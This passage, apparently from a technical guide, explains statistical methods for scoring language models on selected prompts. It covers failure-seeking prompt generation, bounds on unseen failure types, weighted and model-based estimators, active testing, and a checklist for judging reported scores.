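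Adding prompts to the pool can reduce the variance of the best selection. In the earlier three-prompt example, one algebra prompt and the legal prompt (0, 0.9) were provably the best pair for A-optimality, with a summed variance of 0.61. If someone adds a better legal prompt with the vector (0, 3), the best pair's summed variance falls to 0.16, and the old pair's factor rises from 1 to 3.8. The evaluator therefore has to solve the relaxation again whenever the pool grows.

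ProEval generates new prompts by giving a language model examples from the pool that the failure-finding rule rates as likely to cause failures, and asking for a harder case with similar features. The new questions tend to have the same subject as the examples, so another version also assigns a topic, balancing topics that have produced failures against those it has rarely tried. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 100 generated questions, with Gemini 3 Pro as the generator and embeddings for the kernel.

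| What the generator received | StrategyQA-style questions | GSM8K-style problems |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 30% | 7% |
| Random examples | 22% | 6% |
| Selected examples | 40% | 28% |
| Selected examples and a topic | 26% | 31% |

Selected examples clearly helped on the mathematics problems. On the StrategyQA-style questions, the generator did better with no examples than with selected examples and a topic, but the questions it wrote without examples were much more alike. For four other target models, guided generation found at least twice as many failures as unguided generation on both tasks.

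These percentages depend on the generator, so they don't usefully measure the system's failure rate. With selected examples and a topic, the StrategyQA-style figure was 26% when Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions and 42% when GPT-5 did. Generated questions may also have wrong reference answers. Huang and colleagues checked 80 by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 90% correctly. On five of the eight it got wrong, the target model gave the same wrong answer, so the test missed those failures.

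An evaluator who wants to measure a failure rate and find new failures should keep the target set fixed while the pool grows, so that the average prompt vector c continues to describe the stated population. Generated prompts can still be selected if their answers are informative about that population, but generating a prompt is not a sufficient reason to include it in the average.

No selection method can list the kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, but we can estimate how often they will occur. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of failure types seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If 12 failure types appear exactly once in 1,000 random sessions, the chance that the next session contains a new type is about 1.2%.

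An evaluator who checks this estimate repeatedly and stops when it looks low enough tends to stop too early. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that remains valid however often the evaluator checks. In a simplified version of the method, the evaluator bets against each candidate rate u. Each session with no new type of failure multiplies the stake by 1 + u, and each session with a new type multiplies it by u. If new types appear at rate u or more, the stake should not grow on average, so a twentyfold gain is strong evidence that the rate is lower. For u = 3%, a twentyfold gain takes about 102 sessions without a new type, close to the 100 in the calculation for a fixed sample. The full method averages over bets of different sizes and starting times, because the chance of a new type falls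 as testing goes on.

The basic version requires random sessions from the population the system will serve, and an extension allows a different sampling distribution if the evaluator knows how it differs. Prompts chosen for their information or their likelihood of failure do not meet the basic requirement. An evaluator with 1,000 runs could therefore draw 500 at random, to estimate the failure rate and calculate this bound, and use the other 500 to search for failures. If all 500 random runs were safe, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 0.6%, whatever the search found.

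## Reporting a score from prompts that were not chosen at random

Suppose a pool has 800 easy prompts, which a system passes 95% of the time, and 200 hard ones, which it passes half the time. The system's pass rate on the pool is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. Selecting prompts for informative answers favours the hard ones, because p(1 − p), the variance of a pass-or-fail result with pass probability p, is 0.25 for them and about 0.05 for the easy ones. If the evaluator runs 80 hard prompts and 20 easy ones, the expected pass rate in the sample is 59%. The usual 95% interval would run from 49% to 69%, and running more prompts in the same proportions would narrow it around 59% rather than 86%.

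Scores on the selected prompts can also rank two systems in the wrong order. A second system that passes 99% of the easy prompts and 40% of the hard ones has a pool pass rate of 87%, slightly above the first system's. On the selected prompts it would score 52%, seven points below the first.

An evaluator can correct the score by predicting the missing answers with a statistical model, or by drawing prompts with known probabilities and weighting the answers.

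### Predicting the missing answers

The model-based estimate adds the number of passes the evaluator saw to the predicted pass probabilities of all the other prompts, then divides by n. In the example, the evaluator sees about 40 passes on hard prompts and 19 on easy ones. If the model correctly predicts a 50% chance of passing for each of the other 120 hard prompts and 95% for each of the other 780 easy ones, those predictions add 60 and 741 expected passes. The total is about 860 out of 1,000, or 86%.

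This works only if the predictions are right. Suppose the new system often breaks the required answer format and passes just 85% of the easy prompts, while the model, fitted to older systems, still predicts 95%. The true pass rate would be 78%. The evaluator would see about 17 passes on the 20 easy prompts instead of 19, a difference that could easily be put down to chance. The estimate would stay near 86%, and running more hard prompts would not reveal the error.

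A more flexible model is not necessarily better. When Smola replaced the Gaussian predictions of benchmark scores with low-rank matrix completion, a standard way to fill gaps in a table, the results were not significantly better. A pretrained network for the same task did far worse.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 ways of estimating a full benchmark score from at most 50 answers, on 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each. The second-best method was one of the simplest. It draws questions at random and predicts the full score from the answers with a ridge regression, a linear regression with shrunken coefficients. Its error was on average 37% lower than if the scores on random questions were simply averaged. Trying 10,000 random samples and keeping the most promising one increased the reduction only to 42%. GP-IRT, the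 best earlier method, which combines clustering with item response theory, achieved a 30% reduction. Most of the benefit therefore came from the regression and not from careful selection, as in the adaptive tests described earlier.

Those results are for new models drawn at random from the same collection as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues also fitted each method to the weaker half of the models and tested it on the top 30%. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

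| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 | Stronger models, 50 | Stronger models, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random, with regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

For stronger models, the regression was off by more than 11 points even with 200 questions. More answers reduce errors due to chance, but this error arose because the regression had learned a relationship from weak models that didn't hold for stronger ones. Developers usually expect a new model to be better than the old ones, so the result for stronger models is the more realistic case.

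Zhang and colleagues also conclude that random sampling with twice as many questions beats every other method. Their average results support this for stronger models but not for similar ones. For similar models, the regression had a lower error with 50 questions (2.9) than the plain average had with 100 (3.3).

### Weighting answers by known probabilities

The sampling-based remedy comes from survey statistics. The evaluator gives every prompt i a probability πᵢ of entering the sample, draws the sample, and calculates

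estimate = (1/n) Σ yᵢ/πᵢ, with the sum running over the sampled prompts.

Prompt i enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then contributes yᵢ/πᵢ, so its average contribution is yᵢ. The estimate is therefore right on average for any system, even without a response model. Statisticians call it the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

In the example, the evaluator could draw 80 of the 200 hard prompts at random (probability 0.4, weight 2.5) and 20 of the 800 easy ones (probability 0.025, weight 40). The 40 hard passes then count as 100 and the 19 easy passes as 760, so the estimate is again 86%. If the system instead passes only 85% of the easy prompts, the 17 easy passes count as 680 and the estimate falls to the correct 78%.

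The estimate is right on average, but with the original pass rates its standard error is 4.1 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for 100 prompts drawn uniformly from the pool. The best split is about 64 easy prompts and 36 hard ones, with a standard error of 2.7 points. For a pool score, the ideal selection probabilities are proportional to √(p(1 − p)), not p(1 − p). A prompt with a 99% pass rate should therefore be a fifth as likely to be sampled as one with a 50% pass rate.

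An evaluator with predictions fᵢ can combine both remedies:

estimate = (1/n) Σ fᵢ over the pool + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ over the sample.

The first term is the average prediction, and the second corrects it with the weighted errors in the sample. If the evaluator fixes the predictions before seeing the answers, bad predictions make the estimate noisier but not biased. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) traces this "difference estimator" to survey work of the 1970s.

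Zhang and colleagues tried a version that works with uniformly random questions and predicts each answer from the source models' answers. With 50 questions on stronger models, its error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the plain average, and it did better on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. This version's advantage nearly disappeared with 200 questions. No other method reliably helped with stronger models.

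The evaluator must set each prompt's probability of selection before drawing the sample, because estimating it afterwards is unreliable. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Keeping only the problems the model had solved raised the measured rate by about 7 points. Correcting for this selection with weights estimated from the number of steps in each problem removed 23% of the gap, and a more flexible version removed 34%.

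### Using the relaxed fractions as probabilities

Most of the fractions from the relaxation can be zero, which makes them poor sampling probabilities even though each lies between 0 and 1 and they add up to the budget. In the earlier case of four abilities and a budget of 100, an optimal solution needs at most 110 nonzero fractions. In a pool of 1,000, about 900 prompts could then never enter the sample, and no weighting of the others can represent them. If exactly 100 prompts have a fraction of 1, every weight is 1 and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate cannot exceed 10%. Dividing by 100 instead of 1,000 gives the raw pass rate. The difference estimator would use predictions for the excluded prompts, but nothing would correct the errors in those predictions.

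Mirror descent leaves tiny positive fractions instead of zeros, which is hardly better. A prompt with a fraction of 0.0001 has a weight of 10,000, so passing that one prompt would add 10 to an estimate that should lie between 0 and 1.

The usual fix is to mix in some uniform sampling. With a 20% uniform share, the new probability is

0.8πᵢ + 0.2k/n.

These probabilities still add up to k. For n = 1,000 and k = 100, the smallest probability is 0.02, so the largest weight is 50, compared with 10 under uniform sampling. A prompt that was certain to be selected now has a probability of 0.82.

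The table shows how large this disadvantage is when 100 prompts have a fraction of 1 and the other 900 have 0. The figures hold if the draws are independent and the prediction errors are equally large for all prompts and average to zero.

| Uniform share | Smallest probability | Largest weight | Variance relative to uniform sampling | Random prompts needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
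| 5% | 0.005 | 200 | 19.9 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 50 | 4.9 | 22 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 20 | 1.9 | 55 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 100 |

With a 20% uniform share, the sample contains on average 82 of the favoured prompts and 18 of the others. Because those 18 have to represent 900 prompts, the 100 runs estimate the pool score only as precisely as 22 random ones would. The mixture would beat uniform sampling only if the squared prediction errors were more than 41 times as large on the favoured prompts as on the rest. For a related estimator, *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proves a variance bound that is inversely proportional to the lowest probability allowed.

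The fractions that are optimal for measuring abilities are therefore poor sampling probabilities for estimating a pool score. An evaluator who needs both abilities and a pool score could run a rounded list of 80 prompts and add 20 drawn at random from the other 920, giving each of those 20 a weight of 46. The resulting pool score is about as imprecise as with the 20% mixture, but the method is much simpler.

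If the pool score is the main goal, it is better to start from sampling probabilities designed to estimate it. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows that the best rule samples each prompt in proportion to the typical size of its prediction error. Since evaluators can only guess at these errors, the method mixes this rule with uniform sampling, trying many proportions and picking the one with the lowest estimated variance. A more cautious version assumes that the error estimates are wrong by some amount, in the most harmful way. With reliable error estimates and large samples, the result is never worse than uniform sampling. In a survey example with a poorly trained predictor, sampling by estimated uncertainty alone did worse than uniform sampling, but the mixture did better than both.

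Independent coin flips also make the sample size vary. Skalnes and Oberst repeat the whole set of flips until exactly k prompts are selected. This would distort the selection probabilities, so they first adjust the coins' probabilities with a known algorithm. They prove that in large samples the variance is never higher than with independent flips, and it can be much lower if the predictions are systematically too high or too low. The proof requires selection probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1, which is another reason to mix in uniform sampling.

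### Factorized Active Querying

*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) presents Factorized Active Querying, which combines predictions, adaptive selection and known probabilities. Its factor model is logistic with several abilities, as in item response theory, and the evaluator can fit it to an incomplete table of past results. The method first estimates a new model's abilities as the average of past models' abilities, then updates the estimate after each answer.

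The method draws questions one at a time. Early on, it favours questions that would most reduce the uncertainty about the average score, as c-optimality does. Later it shifts towards questions with a large √(p(1 − p)). It always mixes in a uniform share, for which 5% was a robust default. If q is the probability of drawing a particular question, each draw gives the estimate

average prediction + (y − predicted probability) / (nq),

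and the final score is the average over all draws. For example, suppose the average prediction for 1,000 questions is 0.70, and the method draws a question with q = 0.002 and a predicted pass probability of 0.6. A pass gives 0.90 and a failure gives 0.40. Single estimates can even fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but their average is unbiased however wrong the factor model is. Wu and colleagues also prove that the 95% intervals have approximately the right coverage in large problems.

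The method was tested on about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, with the older half used as past results and the newer half as test cases. The two question sets had 12,000 and 9,500 questions. With complete past results, the method needed only a fifth to a quarter as many questions as uniform sampling to produce intervals of the same width. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 1,500 questions gave intervals about as narrow as 7,500 sampled uniformly. The intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, and coverage did not vary systematically with a model's release date or accuracy.

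The fivefold saving is relative to an unusually weak form of uniform sampling, which decides independently at random whether to include each question, then divides the number of passes by the planned number of questions instead of the actual number. Its variance is about 1/(1 − accuracy) times that of an ordinary random sample, so for a model with 40% accuracy, the saving relative to an ordinary sample would be threefold. The method's effective sample size was 1.8 to 2.4 times that of the best of several baselines that also used past results.

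Factorized Active Querying's advantage was largest at small budgets. When the budget exceeded roughly a tenth of the questions, a method that used the same predictions but went through the questions in a fixed order could give narrower intervals. Factorized Active Querying can draw the same question twice, and it gives uniform sampling only a small share of the probability, which produces large weights. The best competing version gave uniform sampling a 75% share.

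Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, removed the repeats, which improved precision on both question sets. They also found that the method's intervals can be seriously unreliable when events are rare. In a dataset of 142,404 card transactions, 223 were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, the method's 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 65% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform sampling. The predictor gave 39 of the fraudulent transactions a fraud probability below 1%, so the method rarely sampled them. When a sample missed them, the estimate was probably too low and the interval too narrow. Rare safety failures could cause the same problem, especially on prompts that every past system answered safely.

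These intervals also assume that the evaluator fixes the number of questions in advance, instead of stopping when the interval looks narrow enough. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) constructs intervals that stay valid however often the evaluator checks them, using bets like those in the bound on unknown failures. Low sampling probabilities limit the size of the bets, which makes these intervals shrink more slowly. In a test of whether the score is 0.5, the largest allowed bet is 0.67 under uniform sampling but 0.18 if some question has only a fifth of the uniform probability. In the paper's experiments, uniform sampling sometimes beat the adaptive rules.

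### Active testing with a cheap surrogate

Active testing was designed for cases in which the correct answers are expensive to obtain. It estimates a system's average loss on a pool by drawing prompts without repeats and weighting each loss. At step j of k, the weight is

1 + (n − k)/(n − j) × [1/((n − j + 1)q) − 1],

where q is the probability with which that step picked its prompt. Under uniform sampling, q is 1/(n − j + 1) and every weight is 1. With a pool of 1,000 and a budget of 100, a first prompt with twice the uniform probability gets a weight of 0.55, and one with a fifth of it gets 4.6. The result, called the levelled unbiased risk estimator, is right on average.

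The best sampling probabilities are proportional to the expected loss, which a second model, the surrogate, predicts. Earlier versions of this method retrained the surrogate after each new label, which takes a lot of compute for language models. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) instead makes a surrogate by putting a few labelled examples in a language model's prompt, and does not update the surrogate afterwards. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model ten times as large.

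On four text-classification tasks, this reduced the squared error of the estimated loss by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. Random sampling would need about 47% more prompts to achieve the same reduction. Using the surrogate to estimate the loss directly, without weighting, usually did much worse, because nothing corrected the surrogate's mistakes.

The standard version of active testing runs the tested system on the whole pool before choosing which answers to label, so it saves labels but not runs. Berrada and colleagues also tried choosing prompts by the surrogate's own uncertainty, which requires running the system only on the selected prompts. They found this surprisingly effective. In a related test, where all the labels were already known and the aim was to save runs, active testing beat random sampling on three of four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

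Wrong labels can undo the benefit of active testing. On a set of film-review sentences, the method failed when the surrogate was as large as the tested model. Of the 45 sentences with the tested model's highest losses, 75% had wrong labels. A strong surrogate probably agrees with the tested model on such sentences and gives them low sampling probabilities, so the few that are sampled have both a large loss and a large weight. Removing the high-loss sentences solved the problem.

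### Checking someone else's selected evaluation

A reader can check five things before relying on a score from selected prompts:

- **Target population.** The evaluator should state which pool or stream of requests the score describes, and whether it includes prompts generated to cause failures.
- **Random baseline.** The comparison should include the same number of random prompts, scored both with a plain average and with the same statistical model, to separate the benefit of selection from that of the model.
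- **Random audit sample.** Some prompts should come from the whole pool at random, with predictions recorded before the run. An audit of 50 prompts has a standard error of about 6 points at a pass rate of 78%, so it would probably reveal a 20-point error but could easily miss the 8-point error in the example above. If the score uses weights w, the reader can also calculate (Σw)²/Σw², a rough measure of how many equally weighted answers the sample is worth. For the 20% mixture, this gives 22.
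- **Interval coverage on held-out systems.** About 95% of the 95% intervals should contain the score on the full pool, including for systems newer and stronger than those used for fitting. With 20 held-out systems, even correct intervals have about an 8% chance of covering 17 or fewer. Sampling-based methods allow a better check, because the evaluator can draw many samples for each system.
- **Date of last calibration.** The evaluator should say when they last fitted the model and how strong the best system in the data was. If the tested system is stronger, a model-based score could be off by ten points or more. A sampling-based score remains unbiased, but it may be no more precise than one from a random sample.
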